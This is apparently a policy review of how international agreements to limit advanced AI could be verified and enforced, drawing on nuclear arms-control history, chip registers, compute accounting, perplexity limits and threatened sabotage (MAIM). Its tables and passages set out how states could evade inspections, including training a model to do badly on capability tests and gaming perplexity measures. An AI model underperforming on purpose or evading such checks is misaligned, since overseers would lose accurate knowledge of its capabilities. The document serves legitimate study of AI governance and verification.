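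The paper uses the INF Treaty as its example of inspections becoming safe enough. American negotiators first demanded access to any missile-related site at any time, then realised that Soviet inspectors would get the same right. Officials nicknamed the idea "Fruit Loops" because it would have let the Soviet Union inspect the factory that made the breakfast cereal. The final treaty protected each side's important sites, and Soviet leaders decided that inspections were less dangerous than their generals claimed. When the Politburo discussed inspecting conventional forces, the chief of the General Staff objected that foreigners would "see all that shame", meaning the poor state of Soviet divisions in Europe.

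This case fits the theory, but it is hard to tell whether Gorbachev wanted a treaty because inspections had come to look safe, or the reverse.

### The argument that politics is the obstacle

In early 1963, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year to check a ban on all nuclear tests. The United States wanted seven. Both numbers were political judgements about how much doubt a government should accept. Neither came from a seismologist, as *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) points out. The two sides also disagreed on other points, and the treaty they signed that year left out underground tests, the ones that needed inspections.

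Politicians who don't want an arms control deal can always ask for another safeguard. Daley draws on Nancy Gallagher's history of the politics of nuclear verification to explain how opponents of a test ban used real technical uncertainty. A country could muffle an explosion by setting it off in a large underground cavity. Supporters of the ban stressed how hard this would be, while opponents treated the possibility alone as a reason to reject the treaty.

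Coe and Vaynman answer that domestic quarrels over verification matter only because inspections are dangerous. If inspections were harmless, governments could adopt whatever level the most suspicious faction demanded. That works if the faction is honestly worried about cheating, but not if it dislikes the treaty itself and will raise its demands whenever they are met. Four extra visits a year probably wouldn't have changed the military balance in 1963, so politics seems to explain at least part of that failure.

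### Which technologies are hardest to inspect

Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, argue that the trade-off is much worse for some technologies because of two variables, distinguishability and integration. Having a civilian counterpart can't alone explain the difference, because almost every weapon has one. Distinguishability here means how easily an outsider can tell military uses from civilian ones, given what the technology looks like, how states develop and deploy it, and how fast they could convert it. If it is low, inspectors need to see more. Integration means how widely the armed forces and the economy use the technology. If it is high, inspectors learn more about other things while they look.

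| | Few uses | Many uses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Easy to tell apart** | Best prospects. Long-range missiles since 1970, early satellites. | Modest prospects. States rely on their own intelligence or restrict where inspectors go. Warships, combat aircraft, tanks. |
| **Hard to tell apart** | Modest prospects. States accept intrusive inspections of a narrow set of activities. Nuclear materials, chemical weapons. | Worst prospects, the "dead zone". Cyber weapons, recent drones, modern biotechnology, satellites since 1970. |

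Nuclear technology shows why integration matters. A plant that enriches uranium for power stations can also enrich it for bombs, so checking its use required inspectors inside. States accepted inspections because inspecting a nuclear plant reveals little about their tanks, aircraft or the rest of their economy.

Satellites moved from the group with the best prospects for arms control to the group with the worst. In the 1960s American intelligence could tell a scientific satellite from a weapon fairly easily, and the 1967 Outer Space Treaty banned nuclear weapons in orbit without requiring inspections. By the late 1970s a spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also wreck it. Soviet negotiators wanted to count the American Space Shuttle as an anti-satellite weapon. The United States refused, but struggled to prove that it wasn't one. The Reagan administration later told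 Congress that inspections would risk exposing sensitive information. Three rounds of talks on anti-satellite weapons failed.

Vaynman and Volpe's explanation of SALT I differs from the one Vaynman gave with Coe. They say the United States and the Soviet Union had begun putting military missiles in silos while still launching space rockets from open pads, so each could tell the other's missiles from its space rockets. Satellites improved over the same years, so the case can't really show which change mattered more.

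The data cover 24 weapon technologies in 29 episodes, because some technologies changed groups over time. Only five episodes fall in the dead zone. Biotechnology is the only one of the five in which states reached an agreement, banning biological weapons in 1972. But the ban had no effective verification, and the Soviet Union ran an enormous secret programme. This case suggests that governments will sometimes sign a treaty they can't check, and that doing so may be unwise.

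### Where AI fits

Vaynman and Volpe put AI in the dead zone because military and civilian systems may differ only in their software, and because states will use AI so widely that inspectors could learn about almost anything. They argue in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) that an AI version of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear plants, would fail for these reasons.

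Their historical data are weaker support for this than they may seem. The data leave out technologies that only improve other weapons, such as electricity and microprocessors, and AI is in large part a technology of that kind. "AI" also covers several things that a treaty might limit, and they differ a good deal:

| What the treaty limits | What outsiders can see | What inspection could expose |
| --- | --- | --- |
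| Chips | Physical objects from a few suppliers, but the same chip can serve civilian or military work | How much compute a state has and how fast it could get more |
| Data centres | Large buildings with heavy power use, but not the work inside | Companies' training methods, bottlenecks, intelligence and military work |
| Model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) | Almost nothing, and a copy looks like any other file | The model itself, if inspectors can copy it |
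| Military applications | Sometimes a distinctive weapon, but not what its software can do | How the weapon chooses targets and how to defeat it |

A treaty on chips and data centres can partly avoid having to distinguish military from civilian use by limiting both. Coe and Vaynman mention that the interwar powers could have made armies easier to monitor by banning all motor vehicles, including civilian ones. No government would have accepted such a ban. Limiting every very large training run, whatever its purpose, would be a smaller sacrifice than giving up cars, though it would still mean giving up some valuable civilian AI. Such a limit suits an agreement not to build superintelligence better than one to restrict military AI, which would still require inspectors to work out what each system was for.

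Data centres still pose the disclosure problem. Daley places large computing clusters between missile silos and biotechnology, since they are easy to find but may run commercial, scientific and secret work on the same chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) recommends building AI data centres away from other data centres and sensitive military sites. This would deliberately reduce integration, much as nuclear plants already stand apart from the rest of a country's forces. The paper also recommends keeping model weights at a few well-guarded, monitored sites. Inspectors have little to look for once someone has copied the weights elsewhere.

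In their 2025 chapter, Vaynman and Volpe propose that leading states and companies form a cartel and agree to make military AI recognisable, for example with special chips, isolated networks or digital watermarks. This would help inspectors identify the systems that states declare. But a cheater could leave the watermark off, so inspectors would still have to check supposedly civilian systems. In an earlier article, Vaynman and Volpe suggested limiting what states do with AI instead of what they possess. A victim could then respond only after the damage was done, which may be tolerable for a drone strike but not for a decisive strategic advantage.

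Other critics would object to AI arms control even if inspections worked. Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake*, stress how much power AI could give a state. NIPP (2026), an American think tank, argues that AI is a general-purpose capability, not a class of weapons to count, and that China is behind and would gain by slowing everyone else down. If American leaders believe this, better inspections won't persuade them to sign. Daley accepts the general point that verification can't create a shared interest in restraint.

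### Showing compliance without showing everything else

The INF negotiators found a way to check for banned missiles while revealing less about permitted ones. A Soviet factory made the permitted SS-25, whose first stage was identical to that of the banned SS-20. Opening every canister would have shown American inspectors too much about the SS-25, so they used an X-ray device, CargoScan, to measure the second stage, where the two missiles differed in size.

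CargoScan was a forerunner of the information barrier, a device or procedure that gives inspectors the answer they need and holds back the rest. A barrier for nuclear warheads might take a detailed radiation measurement but show only a green or red light. Both sides have to trust it. The host worries that it secretly records more than it shows, and the inspector worries that the host has rigged it to show green. Even with CargoScan, Moscow later complained that the images were several centimetres larger than the treaty allowed.

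A zero-knowledge proof is meant to let an inspector check a claim without collecting the secret. Suppose a host wants to prove that two sealed boxes hold the same number of coins without revealing that the number is 37. The host prepares two bags, each with 63 coins. The inspector chooses which box's coins go into which bag, and then counts 100 coins in each. If one box had held only 30 coins, the host could have put 70 in one of the bags, but the inspector would have had an even chance of choosing the wrong pairing and finding 107 and 93. Over five rounds, with newly prepared bags each time, the inspector would catch this trick 97% of the time. Researchers have proposed a similar test that uses radiation to compare warheads. The inspector also needs to know that one of the warheads is real, because two identical fakes would pass.

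Vaynman's *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021) explains why such methods can't remove the trade-off completely. To convince the host that a sensor collects only what the treaty allows, the inspector may have to reveal how the sensor works. Some of the information needed to verify compliance is also information the host needs to keep secret. For example, a list of military bases lets inspectors check them but also gives the other side a list of targets. A neutral third party could keep such information to itself, but both governments would have to trust it, and Iraq had good reason not to trust the United Nations inspectors.

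AI may make small leaks more revealing. Daley warns that a series of harmless-looking reports from a data centre could show how often a laboratory runs experiments, especially if an AI system combines them with satellite images and hiring records. The host also has to consider what better systems might learn from the same reports in ten years. Daley wants tests of how much each verification method leaks before governments rely on it. Researchers have measured and reduced leakage in six narrow tasks, but not across a whole treaty with a hostile government trying to learn as much as it can.

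## Applying limits and verification to advanced AI

An agreement not to build superintelligence would need a rule that inspectors can check. The rule could limit what goes into an AI system, such as chips and electricity. It could also cap the system's test scores or restrict its military uses.

### What a treaty could limit

| Limit on | What a monitor would see | How a state could comply on paper and still advance |
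| --- | --- | --- |
| Compute in one training run | Records of the run, and the chips and power it used | Improve the algorithms, or do more of the work after the main run |
| Chips held | Sales records, serial numbers, racks of chips | Swap old chips for faster ones, or rent chips abroad |
| Data-centre power | Substations, cooling equipment, meter readings | Buy chips that do more work per watt, or use many small sites |
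| Automated AI research | Logs showing what each computing job was for | Relabel the research as safety work or product development |
| Measured capability | Test scores | Train the model to do badly on the tests, or keep a better one out of sight |
| Military uses | Weapons trials, exercises, some training data | Train a small model in secret, or add the banned function later in software |

Limits on inputs are the easiest to check, but they are the least informative about what a system can do. A limit on the size of training runs, for example, misses distillation, in which developers train a small model on the answers of a larger one. Dodge and Hochberg say that the Chinese company DeepSeek almost certainly used the outputs of Western models to train its R1 model, which reportedly cost less than $6 million. A small run can therefore gain some of the benefit of a much larger one.

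A limit on automated research targets the feedback loop that could widen a small lead. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that each company log all its computing work and cap the share used to make AI more capable, which falls from 66% to 20% in their example. They admit that companies could get round the basic version, but think extra auditing could keep the error to about 6%. If that means 6% of all the company's compute, a company allowed 20% could be using 26%, which is 30% more than the rule permits.

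The auditors would also have to decide what counts as capabilities research. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, would count doubtful cases against the limit, because missing some capabilities research does more harm than restricting some harmless work. The simplest rule would count everything an AI company does. Relabelling capabilities research would then be pointless, but safety research would have to compete with it for the same allowance.

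Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, also wants a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists this among Amodei's principles for legislation, along with giving outside evaluators much the same access as employees. These proposals are for companies under a government that wants to enforce the rules. They would be weaker in a treaty, because a government that wanted to cheat could order its companies to falsify the logs.

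Test scores measure what rivals fear more directly, but they are hard to trust. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues at METR (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that AI abilities relevant to AI research are improving quickly and getting harder to measure. Nuclear inspectors can compare a physical measurement with an agreed standard. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* points out that AI has no equivalent yet. Researchers are trying to predict what a model will do from its internal workings, but their methods don't give results that the whole field would accept.

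The same paper describes an experiment that gives a reason to limit particular military uses of AI. Five language models played national decision-makers in simulated crises. All five escalated, sometimes suddenly, and a few runs ended in violent or nuclear action. A ban on AI in nuclear launch decisions might therefore appeal to both sides. But the Pentagon's command-and-control programme aims to link nuclear command to a wider network that uses AI to speed up commanders' decisions. An inspector checking the ban would have to examine the workings of much of that network, which few governments would allow.

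### What inspectors need to establish

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, break the problem into four claims that inspectors would have to check:

- The state produced its declared models, and their outputs, in the way it says.
- Those models, and the data and code behind them, obey the rules.
- The state has accounted for all the computing done in its known data centres.
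- It has no hidden data centres or large scattered collections of chips.

A cheater will choose the violation that inspectors are least likely to detect. If inspectors have a 95% chance of finding a hidden data centre but only a 20% chance of noticing secret work in a declared one, the cheater will use the declared one and go undetected 80% of the time.

A chip register would record the serial number of every advanced chip and track it from the factory to the data centre to the scrapyard, much as START I did with mobile missiles. Inspectors would visit sites and check a random sample of chips against the register. The register would work best if it began at the few factories able to make such chips. It would miss chips that had already been smuggled or that were made in a secret factory. If the world made five million advanced chips a year, losing track of 2% would leave 100,000 unaccounted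 for.

States can search satellite images for buildings with unusually large power lines and cooling systems. Nvidia's H100, a chip released in 2022, draws up to 700 watts, or roughly twice that with its share of servers and cooling. A site with 100,000 of them would need about 140 megawatts, as much as 100,000 American homes. A site that size would be difficult to hide, though a state could put the chips beside a smelter or split them between ordinary-looking data centres. A site with 10,000 chips would need only 14 megawatts, which is unremarkable for a factory. Baker and colleagues treat satellite images as a supplement because they are easier to fool than the main methods.

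Once inspectors know where the chips are, they can use power meters and other sensors to estimate how much computing the chips did, then compare the total with the work the state declared. A state that is also doing secret work might blame any excess on inefficient software, so inspectors need a good model of how much power a given job should use.

Small percentage errors in measurement matter because the totals are so large. If a country declares a million chips and the sensors can be wrong by 10%, it could hide the work of 100,000. If that capacity were spread over many sites, it would be hard to use for one big training run, because chips working on the same model have to exchange data constantly. But the country could use it for thousands of small experiments, or to run AI systems that do research.

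A network tap, a device on the cables between chips, gives more detail. It copies the data passing through so that a trusted computer can check whether the traffic fits the declared job. Engineers could add some versions to existing data centres, though the strongest ones need new hardware next to the chips. Both sides would have to examine the taps before trusting them, as with the information barriers for warheads.

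Inspectors can check a training run by repeating parts of it. The host saves a copy of the model at regular intervals, along with the data and code it used in between. Inspectors pick some of these intervals at random, repeat the training on a separate cluster that both sides trust, and see whether they get the next saved copy. Suppose a run has 10,000 intervals and the host has falsified 2% of them. By repeating 100, which takes 1% of the original compute, inspectors would have about an 87% chance of finding at least one falsified interval.

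Inspectors can check a declared training run by repeating intervals of it, but only if a false record gives a detectably different result. Honest results can vary slightly, so inspectors must allow some difference, and a clever host might construct data that passes the test but isn't the data it used. Repeating a declared run also does not reveal a second, undeclared run, so inspectors still have to account for all the chips.

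AI chips could keep signed records of their work, which inspectors could check without seeing the company's data. Developers could build this by combining two features that some chips already have. Secure boot stops a chip from running software without an approved digital signature, and confidential computing protects data while the chip is using it. Baker and colleagues think such chips could eventually leave the smallest margin of error.

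But China would have to trust chips that an American company designed, or the United States would have to trust Chinese ones. Inspectors could scan a few finished chips and compare the circuits with a published design, although researchers have yet to develop a reliable way to do this. The features could also let someone switch the chips off. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve any shutdown.

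Whistleblowers can reveal secret AI projects without any new technology. If 500 people know about a project and each has a 0.5% chance of reporting it in a given year, there is a 92% chance that at least one will do so that year. With 50 people, the chance is 22%. A government could lower both figures by choosing loyal staff and threatening their families. As AI agents take over more research, a secret project may also need fewer people, so whistleblowing could become less effective just when states need it most.

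Baker and colleagues group these methods into six layers, each of which could in principle check all four claims.

| Layer | How ready it is | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Security features in chips | Simple versions are common. A treaty would need much more secure ones. | States may not trust the maker, and owners may have to replace older chips. |
| Network taps | Developers still have to design suitable devices and ways to analyse the data. | The host may tamper with the tap or disguise the traffic. |
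| Power meters and other sensors | Owners could add them to existing chips, but technical problems remain. | Small violations disappear in the measurement error. |
| Whistleblower programmes | Usable now | A small, loyal team may keep the secret. |
| Interviews with staff | Usable now | People may lie convincingly. |
| National intelligence | In use now | Other states can't easily check the findings. |

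If each layer had an independent 30% chance of catching a violation, the three that rely on people would together catch 66% of violations, and all six would catch 88%. The actual gain from adding the technical layers could be larger, because a small team that nobody reports may evade all three people-based layers at once.

There is no firm date for when the technical layers will be ready. Baker and colleagues wrote in July 2025 that many of the technologies did not exist yet or had not faced serious attempts to defeat them. They expect that cheaters could get round these layers until research makes substantial progress, and recommend pilot programmes and teams paid to find weaknesses. Old chips will also remain after secure ones go on sale. If the world's stock of compute doubled every year and every new chip were secure, older chips would provide only an eighth of it after three years. But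 a hidden hoard of 100,000 older chips would still be just as useful to a cheater.

Governments that can't wait for better technical verification methods could give inspectors more access. Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart's survey, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, finds that many of the ideal technical methods aren't feasible yet, but that physical inspections of data centres can often replace them if rivals accept what the inspectors might learn.

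### How long would a secret training run take?

A cheater needs enough time to finish a training run before the other side finds it and responds. The time needed is

days = *C* / (*N* × *s* × *u* × *e* × 86,400)

*C* is the number of operations the run would take with today's methods, *N* is the number of chips, *s* is the number of operations each chip can do per second, and *u* is the share of that speed the chips achieve in practice. The algorithms have become *e* times more efficient, and a day has 86,400 seconds.

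Suppose a state has hidden 100,000 chips, each capable of 10^15 operations a second, about the speed of an H100. If it uses 40% of their capacity, a run of 10^27 operations takes about 290 days. If inspectors find the chips 120 days into the run and governments need another 90 days to agree on a response and carry it out, they can stop the run about 80 days before it finishes.

Now suppose algorithms become three times as efficient in a year. A state that starts at the end of that year with the same number of chips can get the same result in about 96 days. Inspectors working as fast as before would find nothing until more than three weeks after it finished.

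The example can be turned round to ask how many chips the inspectors can afford to miss. With 210 days for detection and response, these are the largest hidden clusters that would still leave time to stop the run:

| | If a dangerous run takes 10^27 operations today | If it takes 10^26 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Starting now | 138,000 chips | 13,800 chips |
| Starting in one year | 46,000 chips | 4,600 chips |
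| Starting in two years | 15,000 chips | 1,500 chips |

The right-hand column may be closer to the truth. According to *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), Anthropic has disclosed that most of the Claude models it released this year used no more than 10^26 operations, including training after the main run. In a reply, Vladimir Nesov points out that the largest models, Mythos and Fable, may have used more. So 10^26 operations may not be enough to match the best model of 2026, but they are enough to get close.

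A threefold yearly efficiency gain also looks low, since it is close to older estimates for language models. Epoch AI measures such gains by attributing to better software any improvement in models that training compute does not explain. METR's estimate that Anthropic's models are improving at 1.9 times their historical rate covers more than efficiency. If efficiency gains had sped up by as much, the yearly gain would be about eightfold, and the inspectors would have to find any group of more than about 1,700 chips within a year. Newer chips are also more than twice as fast as the H100, which would cut every number in the table by more than half.

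Baker and colleagues designed their scheme for projects that use thousands of chips for several months. On these figures, a dangerous run could become too small for the scheme in one to two years.

The 120 days for detection is a guess, since nobody has run an inspection system of this kind. The 90 days for the response is optimistic by the standards of the Cold War, when the United States took six years to get an admission about the Krasnoyarsk radar. However, the rival would have more time after the training run finished, because the cheater would still have to turn the model into weapons or a lasting research lead. But destroying a data centre does much less good once the model exists, because its owner can copy it elsewhere.

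Negotiators could respond by setting the limit far below the dangerous level. A 2025 draft agreement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organisation that wants to halt work towards superintelligence, would ban training runs above 10^24 operations. It would require any cluster more powerful than sixteen H100s to be in a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s at 40% use would take about five years to reach 10^24 operations, so a cluster small enough to escape monitoring would be of little use for training large models. The draft would also prohibit research that leads towards superintelligence or makes the agreement harder to verify, because better algorithms would otherwise allow more capable models to be trained within the limit.

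This would be a far greater sacrifice than banning only future superintelligence. The limit on training compute is a hundredth of what some of this year's Claude models may have used. Inspectors would also have to look for forbidden ideas, which they couldn't detect from physical space or power use.

### Limiting how well a model predicts text

A compute limit gets weaker as algorithms improve, so OpenAI has suggested measuring the resulting model. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) proposes using perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text it hasn't seen.

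In pretraining, the first stage of training, language models learn to predict the next token, a word or part of a word, in an enormous amount of text. To measure the result, researchers give the model new text and record the probability *p* it assigned to each token that actually came next. The loss, or log-perplexity, is the average of −ln *p*, and perplexity is *e* raised to the loss. Lower values mean better predictions. A model that always gives the right token a probability of 25% has a loss of 1.39 and a perplexity of 4. At 50%, the loss is 0.69 and the perplexity is 2.

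Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, expects powerful new abilities to appear when log-perplexity reaches about 0.68 to 0.70, but does not know what they will be. Developers would agree on a limit and not cross it until they could understand and monitor AI well enough to meet a specified standard. For example, they might first need a replacement for the current practice of reading a model's written reasoning to see what it is doing.

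On 30 November 2026, OpenAI's leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman made the broader proposal, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, of evolving limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, with proof of adequate safeguards before each increase. Downes (2026), in a commentary of the same title, dismisses this as a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. That seems too harsh if companies agree on a numerical limit and a condition for exceeding it, but so far they have agreed on neither.

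Limiting how low a model's perplexity can go has an advantage over limiting training compute, because a company that finds a way to train an equally good model with a third of the operations still reaches the limit at the same level of quality. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) also collects evidence that models with lower perplexity can do more without writing out their reasoning, which makes them harder to monitor. A perplexity limit might therefore help preserve chain-of-thought monitoring, one of the main ways of watching what AI systems do.

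However, different companies' scores are hard to compare. Suppose two models predict the same passage equally well, with a total loss of 130. One splits the passage into 130 tokens and scores 1.0 per token, while the other splits it into 200 and scores 0.65, which would be below a minimum of 0.68. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, notes that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, so a simple per-token rule would treat Anthropic unfairly. Measuring loss per character would fix this fairly easily.

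Capability gains made after pretraining are harder to limit. Companies then use reinforcement learning, which rewards the model's better attempts at practice tasks. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 on a measure of capability. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) finds little difference in pretraining between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later. A perplexity limit set at GPT-4's level in 2023 would have allowed nearly all of OpenAI's progress over that time.

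Anthropic replied on 4 December with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), which published the company's own loss figures and offered to work on shared measures. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, calls loss an excellent research tool but sees several problems with using it as a limit. Loss misses what reinforcement learning adds, and companies could game it. Companies would also have an incentive to rely more on reinforcement learning, which has alignment problems of its own, and could spend the pause finding better ways to train.

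Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, show how easily a developer could game a perplexity limit. A developer could build a very capable model that assigns zero probability to the letter Z, which would make its perplexity infinite on any test containing a Z. Auditors would spot this trick, but a developer could find subtler ones. Even honest changes in training methods could make it unclear what a perplexity score means.

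Larsen and colleagues also worry that companies may keep improving their algorithms while the limit holds. Whoever breaks the limit could then use those improvements to jump ahead quickly, and a rival could steal them. Larsen and colleagues still think the limit would be worth having, because it would gain some time and an independent referee could improve the rules as companies found ways round them. They would prefer to limit research on better algorithms as well.

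A treaty between the United States and China would face a further difficulty, because the inspected country would want its model to look less capable than it is. It could hand over an old model and hide the new one. Inspectors would need to know that they were testing the country's best model, so they would still have to find and account for its chips.

### Is AI the wrong kind of thing to count?

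In their July 2026 article for the National Institute for Public Policy, Dodge and Hochberg call it a category error to count and cap a general-purpose technology as if it were a weapon. The same model can write a legal brief in the morning and help with a cyberattack at noon, and an inspector taking stock of the equipment would see no change. What matters in the competition, they say, is computing time, model weights, engineers and electricity, and none of these is suited to inspections or ceilings. (A footnote explains that Claude 4.7 largely wrote this part of the article from a conversation with one of the authors.)

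Dodge and Hochberg also expect China to cheat on a treaty. They argue that American courts would hold American companies to it, while the Chinese Communist Party could make sure Chinese companies ignored it. Instead of a treaty, they propose denying China chips, the machines for making them, cloud computing and skilled people.

Keeping advanced chips out of China, as skeptics of verification recommend, requires the United States to know who makes the chips, who buys them and where they end up. A treaty inspector would need much the same information, so if governments can control chips tightly enough to hold back a rival, they can probably count them well enough to support a treaty. A limit on all very large training runs also doesn't require anyone to determine whether a model will be used to write legal briefs or carry out cyberattacks.

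Dodge and Hochberg could answer that denying China chips is easier than verifying a treaty, because export controls need the help of suppliers and allies rather than China's consent to inspections. Failure could also do more harm under a treaty. If some chips leak through export controls, the United States may still be ahead, but if China hides the same number while the United States keeps to a treaty's limits, the United States may fall behind. Better inspection can reduce that risk.

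Export controls will also work only for a limited time, however. Dodge and Hochberg cite estimates that the West's hold on key parts of the supply chain has a half-life of five to ten years, and they think the upper end requires better enforcement than now. Their examples of poor enforcement include a case in Singapore, where prosecutors accused three men of lying about the destination of servers that contained restricted Nvidia chips. They also cite at least eleven Chinese organisations that sought access to restricted chips through cloud services. These leaks would make a chip register incomplete from the start, but they also weaken export controls. Smuggling will become easier still if good models soon need only a tenth as many chips, because smugglers will have to move proportionately fewer.

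## Enforcing the deal and reassuring the side that falls behind

A government that expects inspectors to catch it may still break a treaty if it thinks the other side will do little in response. *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements* (Iklé, 1960) argued that the risk of detection deters a violator only if it fears that the consequences will outweigh its gains. *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question, "After Detection—What?"* (Roberts, 2001) still treated how the other side responds to a detected violation as the fundamental question about compliance.

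Iklé considered four possible consequences of cheating. World opinion may turn against the cheater, and the injured country may respond politically. The injured country may also take military measures to restore the situation that would have existed without an agreement, or it may go further. A cheater that expects only restoration risks losing little more than the treaty's benefits. In the repeated game used earlier, its payoff would fall from 3 per period to 1. Any extra penalty has to come from the injured country going beyond restoration.

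### Why the usual responses weaken

The injured side can protest, build what the treaty bans, withdraw, impose sanctions or use force. All of these become less useful as a decisive strategic advantage (DSA) gets closer.

Protesting a violation works when the cheater wants something from the other side later. The Soviet Union gave up its Krasnoyarsk radar because it wanted a new treaty. A state that expects to dominate its rival next year has little need for a treaty with that rival, so a protest is less likely to change its behaviour.

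Matching the violation takes time. Suppose a secret project needs two years and the other side discovers it after eighteen months. If the other side also needs two years, it will finish eighteen months after the cheater. With ordinary missiles this delay may be tolerable, because the side that is behind can still retaliate. If the project produces a DSA, there may be no chance to catch up. Leaving the treaty doesn't remove the delay, and it frees the cheater to stop hiding and work faster.

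Sanctions do their damage over years. If they cost the cheater 3% of its national output annually, the loss over ten years is 30% of a year's output. A cheater that expects to win after two years expects to lose only 6%.

Governments can at least save time by agreeing on the punishment beforehand. Under the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, any party could report a serious violation to the UN Security Council, and UN sanctions would return unless the Council voted to keep them lifted. Patell and Guest cite this "snapback" as a precedent for automatic penalties. The snapback meant a friendly power could not protect Iran with a veto, but the sanctions would still have taken time to hurt.

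Force can work faster. The United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites in 2025, but Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, find it hard to imagine the United States or China going to war to stop a nuclear-armed rival from doing something ostensibly harmless. They think either might still risk war to prevent a decisive strategic advantage, as the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba. This would be more likely if the rival's AI were clearly improving itself very quickly. But by then the rival may already have a finished model, and force would come too late.

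### Enforcement by threatened sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes making the threat of force explicit and carrying it out early. It calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM.

They argue that no great power would stand by while a rival built superintelligence alone. The others would expect to be at the rival's mercy if it kept control of the superintelligence, and everybody would be in danger if it didn't. So they would sabotage the project before it was finished, starting with covert interference, then moving to open cyberattacks, and using physical attacks only as a last resort. A government that foresees this has less reason to start the project.

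Hendrycks and colleagues think great powers are already close to this position, because AI projects are easy to spy on and disrupt. They depend on large data centres and a few suppliers, and most companies have weak security. But the authors don't think the situation will be stable unless governments take some further steps:

- Agree on an escalation ladder, an order of responses from mild to severe, so that a state has a chance to back down before the worst ones.
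- Discuss which kinds of AI project would provoke sabotage.
- Build data centres far from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer people.
- Avoid protecting AI projects so heavily that rivals lose the ability to stop them.
- Allow inspections, so that nobody attacks a data centre that only runs consumer services.

The advice against heavy protection resembles the ABM Treaty, under which both superpowers left their cities open to attack. But the missiles aimed at those cities were meant for retaliation, whereas under MAIM a state attacks first, when it sees a project it considers an imminent threat.

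*AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) accepts this difference and argues that critics are wrong to judge MAIM by the standards of nuclear deterrence. MAIM doesn't require a secure second strike, and it can work even if the victim never learns who was responsible. It would also only have to hold for some years, until governments could move to a system they could verify better, whereas nuclear deterrence has helped prevent nuclear war for decades. The simplest version needs no treaty, but the more stable versions include verification and enforcement.

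### Where to draw the line

Hendrycks's main suggested trigger is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research without people. In *Refining MAIM* (2025), an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), David Abecassis argues that this is a poor place to draw the line. By then, little time may be left before a DSA. A state can also approach the line so gradually that no single step seems to justify an attack. For example, the share of short research tasks that OpenAI's agents finish without help doubled between March and October 2026, and it isn't obvious what share should make China act.

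Abecassis also finds the plan for getting inspections circular. States would demand inspections by threatening sabotage, but without inspections they may not know when to carry out the threat.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that in most projections, a recursion takes months or years to produce superintelligence, leaving time to disrupt it. They also say that a vague line can deter. US generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on US infrastructure could bring a nuclear response. They have never specified the threshold, and no rival has tested it. If talks fail, a small act of sabotage can show a rival that it has gone too far.

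The comparison with cyberattacks is imperfect because everybody would notice if the power grid went down, whereas a rise in the share of automated research happens inside a company and is harder to see from outside. Abecassis would draw the line earlier, at making advanced chips or gathering large amounts of compute in one place. Inspectors could check these more easily, but states would have to give up more of the benefits of AI.

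### Acting on poor information

*Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (Jason Ross Arnold, AI Frontiers, 2025) describes two ways intelligence about a rival's AI program could be wrong. American officials might see China stockpiling chips for a national cloud service, mistake this for a bid for superintelligence and order sabotage. Or they might watch the chips and miss a better algorithm. Senior American officials said DeepSeek's release of R1 in January 2025 surprised them.

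False alarms could outnumber real ones even if intelligence is fairly good. Suppose there is a 5% chance in a given year that the rival is making a secret bid. Intelligence agencies raise the alarm in 90% of the years when there is a bid and in 10% of the years when there isn't. The chance that an alarm is real is then

0.05 × 0.9 / (0.05 × 0.9 + 0.95 × 0.1) = 32%

With a 10% false alarm rate, about two alarms in three would be false, but if inspections cut that rate to 1%, only about one in six would be.

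Hendrycks and Khoja say that poor visibility makes any race to superintelligence dangerous, whether or not anyone adopts MAIM, and that the inspections they recommend would help. They are right that the danger would exist without MAIM, but a government with a declared policy of attacking first, and plans ready to carry it out, is probably more likely to act on a false alarm.

MAIM relies on spying, but an agency that learns enough about a rival's project to judge how close it is may also learn how to copy it. Arnold expects both sides to respond with secrecy and disinformation, which would make false alarms more common.

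### Whether sabotage would work

*Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, by the RAND researchers Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), was one of the earliest detailed criticisms of MAIM. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* (Mazarr, 2026) repeats its main points. Both papers argue that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons, and that a country that reached superintelligence before the attack might be able to block it.

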